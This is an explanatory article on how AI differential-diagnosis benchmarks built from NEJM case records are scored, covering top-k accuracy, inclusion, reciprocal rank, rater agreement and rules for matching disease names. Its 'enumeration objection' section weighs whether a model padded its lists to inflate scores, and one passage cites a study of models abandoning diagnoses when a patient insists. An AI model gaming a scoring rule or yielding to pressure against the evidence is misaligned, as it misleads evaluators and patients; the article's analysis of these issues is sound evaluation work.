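# Scoring AI differential diagnoses against a single confirmed diagnosis

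## From a case record to an accuracy figure

A differential diagnosis is a list, usually ranked by likelihood, of the conditions that could explain a patient's illness. Doctors write these lists because most symptoms fit more than one disease. Fever, headache and confusion in a young man may mean bacterial meningitis, which can kill within a day, but tuberculosis, a lymphoma in the brain and several autoimmune diseases can look much the same at the bedside. The treatments can also conflict, since a drug that suppresses the immune system to treat an autoimmune disease may make an infection worse. The list helps the doctor decide which tests to order first and which dangerous conditions to treat before the results come back. As results arrive, the doctor rules out some candidates and moves others up, until one diagnosis explains the findings well enough to act on.

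Language models can write these lists from a description of the patient. To test them, researchers take cases that doctors have already diagnosed, withhold the diagnosis, and check whether it appears on the model's list. Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 this way on 70 difficult cases. The model's first entry agreed with the final diagnosis in 39% of them, and the final diagnosis appeared somewhere in the list in 64%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these percentages don't indicate what AI can do in late 2026, but they are still useful for seeing how a patient's record becomes a number.

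### The cases

The 70 cases came from a series that researchers have used for this purpose for decades. A clinicopathological conference (CPC) is a teaching case from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, printed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). It ends in a confirmed diagnosis, the single final diagnosis recorded for the case, which evaluators use as the correct answer. The physician Richard Cabot and the pathologist James Homer Wright began holding the conferences in 1910, according to the Russell Museum (2025), the hospital's museum of medical history. The first conferences discussed patients who had died. An expert presented the patient's history and offered a diagnosis, which the group then compared with the autopsy. The journal has printed more than 7,000 of the cases since October 1923.

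The printed version still follows that order. It opens with a "Presentation of Case"; *Case 40-2020* (Heller, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), for instance, begins with a 24-year-old man who came to the hospital with headache and Covid-19. A guest physician, the discussant, then reasons from the history and the first test results to a diagnosis. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records*, one of the hospital's pathologists presents the confirmed diagnosis last, with the evidence for it. That evidence used to come mainly from autopsies, but the Russell Museum traces a shift first to surgical biopsy and later to laboratory and genetic tests, imaging and cultures. A diagnosis may therefore be confirmed by examining a slide under a microscope in one case and by a blood test in another.

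Kanjee and colleagues date the use of CPCs for testing diagnostic programs to the 1950s, citing *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* by Ledley and Lusted (1959). Miller, Pople and Myers reported an early systematic trial in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (1982). They ran their program on 19 CPCs because the cases were difficult and contained enough detail for a computer to analyse. The program did about as well as the hospital's clinicians and worse than the discussants.

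Most evaluations score the final answer, which is far quicker to check than an argument, but not everyone thinks it is the right thing to score. Benjamin Castleman, who co-edited a 1960 collection of the conferences, thought a logical analysis of the candidate diagnoses mattered more than naming the right one. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) would grade a list of diagnoses only on the evidence available at the time.

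### One case through the pipeline

One confirmed diagnosis in the GPT-4 study was "encephalitis due to Behçet disease". Encephalitis is inflammation of the brain. Behçet disease is a chronic inflammation of the blood vessels, best known for causing mouth and genital ulcers, that occasionally affects the nervous system.

The case was eligible because of its date. Kanjee and colleagues took CPCs from January 2021 to December 2022, since most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021 and a model that has read a published case may simply remember how it ends. (The first months of their window do fall before that cut-off in the training data.)

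Next, the researchers copied the case text up to the point where the discussant first responds. This removes the discussion and the result but leaves any hints in the history. The study's published examples have no case numbers, but the date and diagnosis of one fit *Case 27-2022* by Venna, Schaefer and Miloslavsky (2022), about a 32-year-old man with two weeks of confusion and headache, two days of fever, and an excess of white cells in the spinal fluid. The case summary describes him as a man with Behçet's disease. If he is the same patient, GPT-4 probably had to judge only whether a known disease had spread to his brain or he had also developed an infection. That is a real clinical question, but a narrower one than identifying a rare disease from scratch.

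Hints about the diagnosis in a case record can raise accuracy considerably, judging by figures in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025). They gave their diagnostic system, Dr. CaBot, the referral letters of 72 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose illness remains undiagnosed after earlier evaluation. The system named the specific diagnosis or the responsible gene in 46 of the 72 cases (64%), but in only 8 of the 26 cases (31%) where the letter did not mention the diagnosis.

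Accuracy also depends on how much of the history the model gets. In a separate experiment on CPCs, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, the opening presentation one clinical event at a time. After the first event, o3's list contained the confirmed diagnosis in 27% of cases; by the fifth, accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues used less of each case than the GPT-4 study did. They tested a medically trained version of Google's PaLM 2 on 302 CPCs, using only the history of the present illness, which they extracted by hand and which averaged about a thousand words. The model was not given the images or laboratory tables that physicians in the same study could consult.

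The next step is to write the prompt. Kanjee and colleagues developed theirs on the first seven CPCs of 2023. The prompt described how the conferences work and requested a differential ranked by probability. GPT-4's lists averaged nine entries. McDuff and colleagues requested the ten most likely diagnoses, one per line. For the Behçet patient, GPT-4 listed ten diagnoses, starting with neuro-Behçet disease, followed by viral, bacterial, tuberculous and fungal meningitis, and then five noninfectious conditions, the last of which was multiple sclerosis.

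Scoring a list requires first splitting it into separate diagnoses. McDuff and colleagues split the output at each new line and removed the numbering. Dr. CaBot writes continuous prose, so Buckley and colleagues had a language model extract up to ten diagnoses. How the list is split can change a diagnosis's rank. The second line of the Behçet list was viral meningitis, with rhinovirus and enterovirus given as examples. Counting these as two diagnoses would move multiple sclerosis from tenth place to eleventh, outside a top-10 count.

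The evaluator then applies a matching rule, which determines whether a listed diagnosis counts as the same as the confirmed one. A program that required identical wording would count "neuro-Behçet disease" as a miss when the confirmed diagnosis was "encephalitis due to Behçet disease". Neuro-Behçet disease is Behçet disease affecting the nervous system, and encephalitis is one form of it. The physicians in the GPT-4 study accepted "neuro-Behçet disease" as the actual diagnosis. McDuff and colleagues also automated this step by prompting Med-PaLM 2, another Google model, for a yes-or-no answer on whether each entry matched the confirmed diagnosis.

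The case therefore counts as a hit at rank 1 and scores 5 on the Bond scale, which grades from 0 to 5 how close a list comes to containing the confirmed diagnosis. GPT-4 ranked the confirmed diagnosis first in 27 of 70 cases, a top-1 accuracy of 39%, and listed it at any rank in 45, an inclusion figure of 64%. Each case accounts for 1.4 percentage points. If a stricter physician had rejected neuro-Behçet disease as a match, the two figures would have fallen to 37% and 63%, because no other entry on that list mentions Behçet disease.

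### Where the correct answer comes from

Researchers have to extract the confirmed diagnosis from the case record, using rules of their own. CPC-Bench, the set of diagnostic tests that Buckley and colleagues built from the CPC archive, defines the final diagnosis as the last section of the case containing the term "diagnosis". This rule is sensible for a series with such a regular format, but it makes the correct answer whatever phrase the journal printed there, at whatever level of detail. Another confirmed diagnosis in the GPT-4 study was "regional myocarditis due to infection with *Listeria monocytogenes*", which names both an inflamed heart muscle and the bacterium that caused it. The case record contains no rule for whether a list must include both to count as correct.

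*Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) took the 302 cases that McDuff and colleagues had used and translated each final diagnosis into codes from the Unified Medical Language System, a large US thesaurus of medical terms. Six diagnoses got no code, and an ambiguous diagnosis could get several. The study then added the diagnoses from the published physician's differential to the target, to measure how many reasonable possibilities a model covers. The median case ended up with eight acceptable concepts, compared with one correct answer per case in the earlier study.

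The diagnosis counted as correct is sometimes itself a hypothesis. Of the 72 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, only 26 had a diagnosis that the network reached by evaluating them (a different 26 from those whose letters didn't reveal a diagnosis). For the other 46, the "correct" answer was the one specialists had suggested after reviewing the records. Dr. CaBot named the specific diagnosis or gene in half of the first group and 72% of the second, so the overall figure of 64% combines results for two kinds of correct answer. The groups are small and the patients differ, so the gap may be due to chance. A system working from a referral letter may also be more likely to match the suggestions of specialists who worked from records.

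Researchers also decide which cases to score. According to the Russell Museum, the series' editor, Nancy Lee Harris, added cases about treatment in 2002 because better laboratory tests and imaging had left fewer true mysteries. The discussant in these cases knows the diagnosis in advance, which is a good reason to leave them out of a test of diagnosis, and the main studies do. McDuff and colleagues dropped 23 of 326 cases for this reason and reported 302 remaining, although 326 minus 23 is 303. CPC-Bench started with the 409 CPCs published between January 2015 and February 2025 and kept the 377 that had a section headed "Differential Diagnosis".

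Length is a weaker reason for leaving a case out. Kanjee and colleagues started with 80 cases and excluded 10, four because they were not diagnostic puzzles and six because they were too long to run as a single chat. Long records may well belong to complicated patients, so these six cases may not resemble the rest. If GPT-4 had attempted them and missed every one, its top-1 accuracy would have been 36%; if it had got them all right, 43%. The share of cases with the confirmed diagnosis anywhere in the differential would have been between 59% and 67%. Excluding the long cases was necessary with the model available at the time, but it creates several percentage points of uncertainty that people usually leave out when they quote the accuracy figure.

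### Measuring agreement between raters

Two physicians graded every list in the GPT-4 study independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave the same grade in 46 of 70 cases, or 66%. Whether that is good depends on how often they would have agreed by chance, and Cohen's kappa is the usual measure that accounts for this.

Suppose two physicians each read 50 lists and mark whether the confirmed diagnosis is there.

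| | Second physician: match | Second physician: no match |
|---|---|---|
| First physician: match | 25 | 5 |
| First physician: no match | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 lists, so the observed agreement is 0.80. But each of them says "match" 60% of the time. If they did so at random, both would say "match" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and both would say "no match" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which makes 52% agreement by luck alone. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

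κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kanjee and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.57, which they call moderate. That is almost the same as in the invented example, even though their raw agreement was 66% rather than 80%, because raters with several grades to choose from agree by chance less often. Working the formula backwards from their figures gives a chance agreement of only about 20%.

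Kappa also depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. If the two physicians still disagree on ten lists, but both say "match" on 38 and "no match" on 2, raw agreement is still 80% but kappa falls to about 0.17, because two people who nearly always say "match" will usually agree by chance. As models improve, more of the verdicts will be "match", so high raw agreement will be weaker evidence that the raters are reliable.

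The 24 disagreements in the GPT-4 study did not all matter equally. A disagreement between scores of 2 and 3 does not change the 64% inclusion figure, while one between 4 and 5 determines whether the case counts as a hit. Even with the cases, the prompt and the lists fixed, an evaluator has four choices that can change the result: how high in the list the confirmed diagnosis must rank, which matching rule to apply, whether to give partial credit for a near miss, and whether physicians or a language model should judge.

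## Counting hits by rank: top-1, top-k and list length

Once an evaluator has decided which entries in the list match the confirmed diagnosis, they can describe each case with a single number, r, the position of the first matching entry. The common measures summarise r over N cases in different ways.

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the confirmed diagnosis appears among the first k entries. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first entry.

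top-k accuracy = (number of cases with r ≤ k) / N

Inclusion counts a match at any position, however long the list is.

inclusion = (number of cases with a match anywhere) / N

Mean reciprocal rank, which comes from research on search engines, is the average of 1/r over all cases, where r is the rank of the confirmed diagnosis in the list. A case with no match scores 0.

mean reciprocal rank = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N

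Suppose a model writes ten-entry lists for five patients.

| Patient | Rank of confirmed diagnosis | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | hit | hit | hit | 1.00 |
| B | 3 | miss | hit | hit | 0.33 |
| C | 7 | miss | miss | hit | 0.14 |
| D | absent | miss | miss | miss | 0 |
| E | 1 | hit | hit | hit | 1.00 |
| Result | | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0.50 |

The same five lists are 40%, 60% or 80% accurate depending on k. Accuracy never falls as k grows, because the first ten entries include the first five. A top-10 figure for one model therefore can't be compared with a top-5 figure for another.

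Even at the same k, the choice of k can decide whether one model looks better than another. One of the CPC-Bench tests gives models only the images and tables from 356 CPCs. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each had the confirmed diagnosis in their first ten entries in 40% of cases, which is a tie. But o3 ranked it first in 19% of cases and Gemini in 13%. (The confidence intervals for those two figures overlap, so the difference may be noise.)

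### What the reader does with the list

The right measure depends on how someone will use the list. Top-1 suits a system whose first answer people will act on without looking further. Top-10 suits a doctor who gives the first ten entries equal attention and ignores the rest, and inclusion suits one who reads every entry, however many there are. Few doctors read in exactly these ways, but acting on a single answer is clearly a different use from reviewing a list.

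Mean reciprocal rank rewards a high position without ignoring the lower ones, but its weights are odd for medicine. A case's score drops by 0.5 when the confirmed diagnosis falls from first place to second, and by the same amount when it falls from second place off the list. For a doctor deciding which tests to order, a diagnosis in second place may mean a short delay, while a missing one may mean that nobody looks for the disease.

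The same list can score very differently on each measure. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) includes a list by o1-preview, an OpenAI model from that year, for a patient infected with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals or fish. The model ranked anthrax of the skin first, tularaemia (another infection that animals can pass to people) second and the correct diagnosis third. The case counts as a miss at top-1 and a hit at top-3, and it enters the mean reciprocal rank as 0.33. None of these measures considers which wrong diagnoses ranked above the correct one, although a false alarm for anthrax is serious.

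Some studies also report the mean rank of the confirmed diagnosis, using only the cases where the list contains it. This number is easy to misread because it leaves out complete misses. Among the five invented patients, the four hits have a mean rank of 3.0. If the model had left patient C's diagnosis off the list instead of ranking it seventh, the mean rank would look better, at 1.7, even though inclusion would fall from 80% to 60% and the mean reciprocal rank from 0.50 to 0.47.

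A similar effect may explain a result from the CPC-Bench experiment that gave o3 each patient's history one event at a time. The share of cases with a hit roughly doubled between the first event and the fifth, but the mean rank improved by only a quarter of a position from the first event to the last. Cases that the model solves late probably enter the average at lower ranks, which limits the improvement.

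### Physicians and models on the same cases

McDuff and colleagues (preprint 2023, *Nature* 2025) had 20 US internists work through the same 302 CPCs as their PaLM 2 model. Two internists read each case, and each first wrote a list of diagnoses without help. One of the two, chosen at random, then revised their list using internet search and other references, while the other could also consult the model.

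On its own, the model ranked the confirmed diagnosis first in 89 cases (29%) and in the top ten in 177 (59%). Physicians had it in their top ten in 34% of cases unassisted, 44% with search and 52% with the model, so physicians who could consult the model still did worse than the model alone. The design of the comparison matters more here than the model's scores, which are only of historical interest.

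The model's lead depends on k. CPC-Bench takes its human baseline from the same physicians, whose top-1 accuracy with search was 24%. The model therefore led them by about 5 percentage points at top-1 and about 15 at top-10.

Some of that widening may come from the instructions. The model was asked for at least ten diagnoses, while the physicians had to write at least three and could write up to ten. For a physician who stopped at four, "top-10" accuracy is really top-4 accuracy. The fairest comparison is at k = 3 or below, where every list is long enough. The model was still ahead at top-1, so the instructions can't account for its whole lead, but they may well have inflated the often-quoted gap of 59% to 34%.

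Later models did much better. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the 2024 preprint, tested o1-preview on 143 CPCs. The model ranked the confirmed diagnosis first in 52% of cases and included it in 78%. On the 377 cases in CPC-Bench, o3 reached 60% at top-1 and 84% at top-10. Its mean reciprocal rank must therefore lie between about 0.62 and 0.72, because the 24% of cases with a hit between second and tenth place earn between 0.1 and 0.5 each.

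Newer models have also overtaken o3. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test of 31 models on 333 clinical tasks, Claude Opus 5 reached the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks, and the average across all models was 73.6%. The test uses different cases and scores diagnoses without ranks, so the 90.7% is not directly comparable with o3's 60% or 84%. As top-10 accuracy approaches 100%, good models will have similar top-10 scores, and top-1 accuracy will distinguish them better.

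### Longer lists

A longer list should do better on inclusion, other things being equal, because each extra entry is another chance of a hit. *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* (Chan, Xu and Lv, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's results on 100 CPCs with published results for GPT-4, and the model with longer lists had lower inclusion. R1's lists averaged 11.9 entries and GPT-4's 9.0, but R1 included the confirmed diagnosis in 48% of cases, against 64% for GPT-4 (P = 0.036). Their top-1 rates were close, at 35% for R1 and 39% for GPT-4.

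Chan and colleagues suggest that R1's inclusion may have been lower because it generated more diagnoses. Longer lists can't directly lower inclusion, since cutting every R1 list to nine entries would have left it at 48% or reduced it. The better explanation is probably that the two models were tested under different conditions. R1's cases ran from August 2022 to January 2025, overlapping with GPT-4's by only a few months, and different people graded the two sets. The result therefore doesn't establish that R1 was the weaker model, though it does show that a model that lists three more diagnoses per case won't necessarily get more hits.

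The published averages also show roughly where R1's hits ranked. In the R1 lists that contained the confirmed diagnosis, that diagnosis had a mean rank of 1.8. If the 35 correct top diagnoses were all at rank 1, the other 13 hits had an average rank of about 4, and at most three of them were in tenth place or lower. Most of the diagnoses at the end of R1's lists therefore had no effect on its score. GPT-4's mean rank was 2.5, and under the same assumption its 18 hits below first place had an average rank of nearly 5.

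A list can also be long without being broad. In another case from the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, the confirmed diagnosis was Langerhans-cell histiocytosis, a rare disease in which certain immune cells build up in the organs, here the lung and liver. GPT-4 gave nine diagnoses and missed it. Seven of the nine had names containing a form of the word "eosinophilic", which refers to a type of white blood cell. GPT-4 seems to have fixed on one finding and listed its possible causes. The list by o1-preview had seven entries, with the right one first. In all three such cases in the preprint, o1-preview succeeded with a shorter list than GPT-4's. However, Brodeur and colleagues chose these cases to show the newer model succeeding where GPT-4 had failed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

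### The enumeration objection

If a measure checks only whether a list includes the confirmed diagnosis, and the list can be any length, a model can score well by naming as many diseases as possible, because wrong entries lose no marks. The newsletter author allenlimd raised this objection to the o1-preview study in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a 2026 eLetter (a short online response) to *Science*. According to the letter, the prompt explicitly set no limit on the length of the differential, and the grading scale gave full marks if the confirmed diagnosis appeared anywhere in it.

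The letter's evidence comes from a subset of 101 CPCs that physicians in the study by McDuff and colleagues had also attempted. allenlimd reports that o1-preview's accuracy was 66.3% for top-1 and 81.2% for top-10. The letter attributes the 15-point gap to listing more diagnoses rather than to diagnostic precision.

The objection to the measure is sound, but the gap is weak evidence that o1-preview exploited it, because honest lists also produce a gap. Suppose that in each case a doctor is 66% sure of the first diagnosis and thinks there is a 15% chance that the answer is one of the next nine. If those estimates are accurate, the doctor's lists will score 66% at top-1 and 81% at top-10 without any padding. The physicians who used search in the earlier study gained about 20 points between top-1 and top-10, more than o1-preview did, and nobody accuses them of padding their lists. Brodeur and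 colleagues also report that o1-preview beat the physician baseline on the 101 cases at top-1, where extra entries can't raise the score.

A better test is to give everyone the same limit on list length. Brodeur and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians wrote differentials from the same records. According to the preprint, a program extracted the individual diagnoses, a language model expanded the abbreviations, and the researchers kept only the first five entries of each list. With only the information from triage, when a nurse first assesses the patient, o1's list contained the confirmed diagnosis or something very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. On admission to the hospital, when much more information was available, o1 scored 81.6% and the physicians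 78.9% and 69.7%.

The five-diagnosis cap rules out very long lists as the explanation for o1's lead at triage. List length could still have contributed, since a physician who wrote three diagnoses would be compared with a model that wrote five. allenlimd considers this the strongest experiment in the study, but describes the 67.1% as the share of cases in which o1 put the correct diagnosis at the top of its list. The figure counts a match or near miss anywhere in the five entries, so it is a much more lenient measure than the top-1 accuracy described in the letter.

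McDuff's study also offers some evidence about padding. Specialists who had seen the full case wrote their own differential, then rated how appropriate the other lists were by comparison, from 1 to 5. If the model had filled out its ten places with implausible diseases, its ratings should have been lower. They averaged 4.34 or 4.43 (the preprint gives both figures), against 3.74 for unassisted physicians. The raters may have been lenient about the last few entries, but they evidently didn't think the model was listing diseases at random.

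### When a broad list is useful

There is also a case for long lists when their purpose is to remind a doctor of possibilities. A doctor who has forgotten about a rare disease benefits from seeing it in eighth place, and may need only a few seconds to dismiss the seven diagnoses above it. Physicians whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed after the study saw similar potential for the model to make their lists more diverse and help them reach a comprehensive one faster. On this view, top-10 accuracy or inclusion measures what the doctor wants from the tool, and top-1 accuracy is too strict.

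How convincing this is depends on how much harm a wrong entry does. If the doctor reads it and moves on, it does very little. If it leads to a scan, a biopsy or a referral, the burden is real and falls partly on the patient. allenlimd points to a related example from the o1-preview study, in which graders scored the model's plans for further testing separately from its diagnoses. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The plan scored 1 out of 2, meaning "helpful", and the rubric gave graders no way to deduct points for tests the patient didn't need. A differential is not a test order, but when a tool produces both, a long list of diagnoses can lead to many tests.

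The simplest way to avoid rewarding very long lists is to fix k. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) has a written rule for this. The model gives one main diagnosis and a separate list of alternatives. A correct main diagnosis counts as rank 1, a match in the first alternative as rank 2, and so on to rank 5. Anything else, including a match further down the list, counts as "none".

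The format of an answer can also affect the rank of the correct diagnosis. In the *Erysipelothrix* case, o1-preview first stated its most likely diagnosis, anthrax, and then repeated it as the first entry of its ranked list. Under the ophthalmology rule, anthrax would occupy both rank 1 and rank 2, and the correct diagnosis would move from third place to fourth. The answer would still be a hit at k = 5, but it would become a miss at k = 3. An evaluator who uses a fixed k should therefore remove duplicates before scoring.

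Another remedy is to report list length alongside accuracy. This lets readers see when two scores come from very different numbers of guesses, though it doesn't correct the scores.

| Who wrote the list | CPCs | List length | Top-1 | In the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with search | 302 | 3 to 10 allowed | 24% | 44% |
| PaLM 2, medically trained | 302 | at least 10 requested | 29% | 59% |
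| GPT-4 | 70 | 9.0 on average | 39% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 11.9 on average | 35% | 48% |
| o1-preview | 143 | no limit | 52% | 78% |
| o3 | 377 | 10 requested | 60% | 84% |

The last column mixes top-10 accuracy with inclusion, and the rows cover different sets of cases, so the table is not a ranking of the models. An average list length can also hide a few very long lists, so a study that reports the average should give the range too.

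A stricter approach is to charge for each entry. One could score a case as 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, minus a fixed penalty c for every diagnosis on the list:

score = hit − c × (number of entries)

With c = 0.03, adding a diagnosis raises the expected score only if it has more than a 3% chance of being the confirmed one. Given the averages from the DeepSeek-R1 comparison, R1 would score 0.48 − 0.03 × 11.9, or about 0.12, and GPT-4 would score 0.64 − 0.03 × 9.0, or about 0.37. GPT-4's lead would grow from 0.16 to about 0.25.

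Choosing c is difficult. A patient with a headache may have only a 2% chance of bacterial meningitis, and under this rule the model would score best by leaving it out. Most doctors would want it on the list, because missing it could be fatal and the test is available. A sensible penalty would have to be smaller for dangerous, treatable diseases, so the evaluator would have to judge every disease on every list. The studies in the table avoid this problem by applying no penalty, which amounts to setting c to zero.

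### Ten separate answers

A score for "ten answers" may come from ten separate runs rather than one list. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, built a test of 897 cases from published case reports and also ran their models on 302 CPCs. They gave each model the same case ten times, with settings that let the answer vary between runs, and counted a hit if any of the ten final diagnoses was correct. They call this "10-shot accuracy", though "10-shot" more often means that the prompt contains ten worked examples. They say this follows McDuff's evaluation, but McDuff's model wrote one list of ten diagnoses in a single answer.

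A model writing a single list has its earlier diagnoses in context, and the instructions push it towards ten different diseases. Separate runs don't share their output, so a model that strongly favours one wrong diagnosis can give it all ten times. The runs are also unranked, so a hit on the tenth counts as much as a hit on the first.

With one attempt per case, o3 was right in 43.0% of the CPCs. With five attempts this rose to 57.9%, and with ten to 62.3%. On the 897 case reports the corresponding figures were 47.0%, 60.9% and 64.5%. The gains are much smaller than they would be if every case were equally hard and each attempt were an independent try. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is

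1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

and with p = 0.43 that comes to 99.6%. The actual figure was 62.3%, so the cases can't have been equally hard. In some of them o3 must have been right nearly every time, and in 38% of them it was wrong ten times out of ten. Repeating the question helps mainly with the cases in between, where the model sometimes finds the diagnosis and sometimes doesn't.

o3's 62.3% is well below the 84% it reached at top-10 on CPC-Bench. It would be tempting to conclude that one list of ten beats ten separate answers by 22 points. But o3 also did worse with a single answer, at 43% against 60% for the first entry of its CPC-Bench lists, so something else accounts for much of the difference. The two tests used different selections of CPCs, different prompts and different language models to decide what counted as a match. The improvement within each test is a safer comparison: 24 points from the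 first entry to the tenth on CPC-Bench, and 19 points from one attempt to ten in the work by Wu and colleagues. That is some support for the single list, though not much.

Ten separate answers are also awkward for a doctor to use, because a correct answer among them helps only if someone knows which one it is, and in the test only the evaluator knows. An evaluator could pool the answers and rank each diagnosis by how many of the ten runs produced it. If six runs give sarcoidosis, three give lymphoma and one gives tuberculosis, tuberculosis is ranked last, where a doctor would expect to find an unlikely diagnosis. Top-1 and top-3 accuracy can then be calculated from this list in the usual way.

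## When two disease names count as the same diagnosis

An evaluator has to recognise the confirmed diagnosis on the model's list before recording its rank. Models rarely use the exact words of the case record, and a different wording may or may not mean a different disease.

### Why comparing text fails

A program that requires identical wording can reject correct diagnoses, because most diseases have several names. *CaRT* (2025), a study of when a model should stop questioning a patient and give a diagnosis, includes "wart" and "verruca vulgaris" as a synonym pair. Some diseases have both a descriptive name and one taken from a person. For example, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis is also called Lou Gehrig's disease. Doctors also abbreviate, and *EarlyDx* (2026), a test built from emergency department visits, gives the example of "CAD" for coronary artery disease.

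*H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how many wordings such a program would face. The researchers asked 22 models for five diagnoses for each of 730 synthetic patients, from a dataset that covers only 49 diseases. The 80,300 answers contained 4,905 distinct strings. These named many more than 49 diseases, because most entries in a differential are diseases the patient turns out not to have. Lim and colleagues translated the strings into 1,507 codes from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which is an average of a little over three wordings per code.

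Different diseases can also have similar names. Carpal tunnel syndrome affects a nerve at the wrist, while cubital tunnel syndrome affects a different nerve at the elbow, but their names differ by only a few letters. A program that allows small spelling differences to account for typos may accept the wrong disease.

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models would drop their leading diagnosis when a patient insisted on a different one, so they had to compare each model's diagnosis before and after. A text comparison would record a change between "Pyogenic hepatic abscesses due to *Fusobacterium* species" and "*Fusobacterium* pyogenic hepatic abscesses", even though they are the same illness.

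Manoranjan and colleagues first looked up both names in the Unified Medical Language System, a thesaurus of medical terms, and counted them as the same if they led to the same entry. Many long, specific names have no entry. If they had compared those names as plain text, the measured rate of changed diagnoses for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna would have risen by 22.2 percentage points on the harder of their two sets of cases. For the other eight models, the rate would have moved by at most 2.6 points. Luna probably writes more names that the thesaurus doesn't contain. In an accuracy test, comparing unlisted names as plain text would mark correct answers as wrong, and could do so far more often for one model than for the rest.

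For names without an entry, they used an encoder, a program that turns each name into a list of numbers so that names with similar meanings lie close together. They accepted two names as the same if the distance between them was below 0.15. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" were 0.148 apart and just passed. Carpal and cubital tunnel syndrome, which are different conditions, also passed, at 0.115. No threshold can accept only the first pair, because the second pair is closer together. None of the five encoder set-ups they tried separated every synonym from every neighbouring disease.

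### Four relations between two names

An evaluator who understands both names perfectly still has to decide how to handle granularity, which is how specific a diagnosis is. Unless the diseases are unrelated, the two names can be related in four main ways.

| The listed diagnosis is | Confirmed diagnosis | Listed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| the same disease under another name | verruca vulgaris | wart |
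| broader | Hodgkin lymphoma | lymphoma |
| more specific | pneumonia | pneumococcal pneumonia |
| a sibling, meaning a different disease in the same group | type 2 diabetes | type 1 diabetes |

Almost everyone accepts the wart synonym and rejects the wrong type of diabetes, but the line between a synonym and a related disease isn't always clear. *ROUNDS* (2026), a study of how models revise diagnoses over several turns, treats "androgenetic alopecia", "female pattern hair loss" and "male pattern baldness" as names for one condition. A dermatologist could equally call female and male pattern hair loss related but distinct conditions.

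Some pairs don't fit the table. Kidney failure may be a complication of diabetes, but it is neither a broader nor a narrower name for it. *ROUNDS* counts a complication as a different disease, but it counts a different stage or severity of the same disease as a match. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) is more lenient because its prompt for comparing two diagnoses includes, as one ground for similarity, that one is a laboratory indicator of the other. High blood sugar could therefore count as diabetes.

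### Missing detail and added detail

An answer broader than the confirmed diagnosis leaves out information, while a more specific one adds a claim that may be wrong. Infective endocarditis, for example, is an infection of the heart's inner lining, usually of a valve. If the confirmed diagnosis is "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*" and the model lists "infective endocarditis", the answer is true but omits the bacterium. If the confirmed diagnosis is only "infective endocarditis" and the model lists the staphylococcal kind, the evaluator can't tell from the confirmed diagnosis alone whether the model is right. It may be, but the patient's blood may instead have grown a streptococcus, or the bacterium may never have been identified.

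One can argue for accepting a more specific answer because anyone with staphylococcal endocarditis has infective endocarditis, and for accepting a broader one because it contains no error. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which describes a test that Microsoft built from 304 CPCs, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) use a similar pair to argue that such differences needn't matter. One physician may write "bacterial endocarditis" and another may name *S. aureus*, yet both may make identical treatment decisions. That is reasonable while the doctor is waiting for blood cultures and has to cover several likely bacteria. Once the laboratory has identified the bacterium, the doctor will usually choose an antibiotic to suit it, so the missing detail matters.

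Published tests differ on whether a broader or narrower diagnosis counts as correct. *MeDxAgent* (2026), a study of models that question a simulated patient, accepts a more specific subtype of the confirmed diagnosis but not a broader disease. *CaRT* accepts a broader disease but not a more specific subtype. For a patient with confirmed Hodgkin lymphoma, "lymphoma" is therefore correct in *CaRT* but would be wrong in *MeDxAgent*. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* rejected both broader and narrower labels. The prompt in *How to Evaluate Medical AI* allows either diagnosis to be a more specific form of the other.

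The rule for deciding when two names count as the same diagnosis can change the score substantially. Suppose that in 100 cases the closest entry on the list is a synonym of the confirmed diagnosis in 40, a broader term in 15, a more specific term in 10 and a sibling in 5, with nothing close in the other 30.

| Accepted in addition to synonyms | Accuracy | A test with this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* |
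| More specific diagnoses | 50% | *MeDxAgent* |
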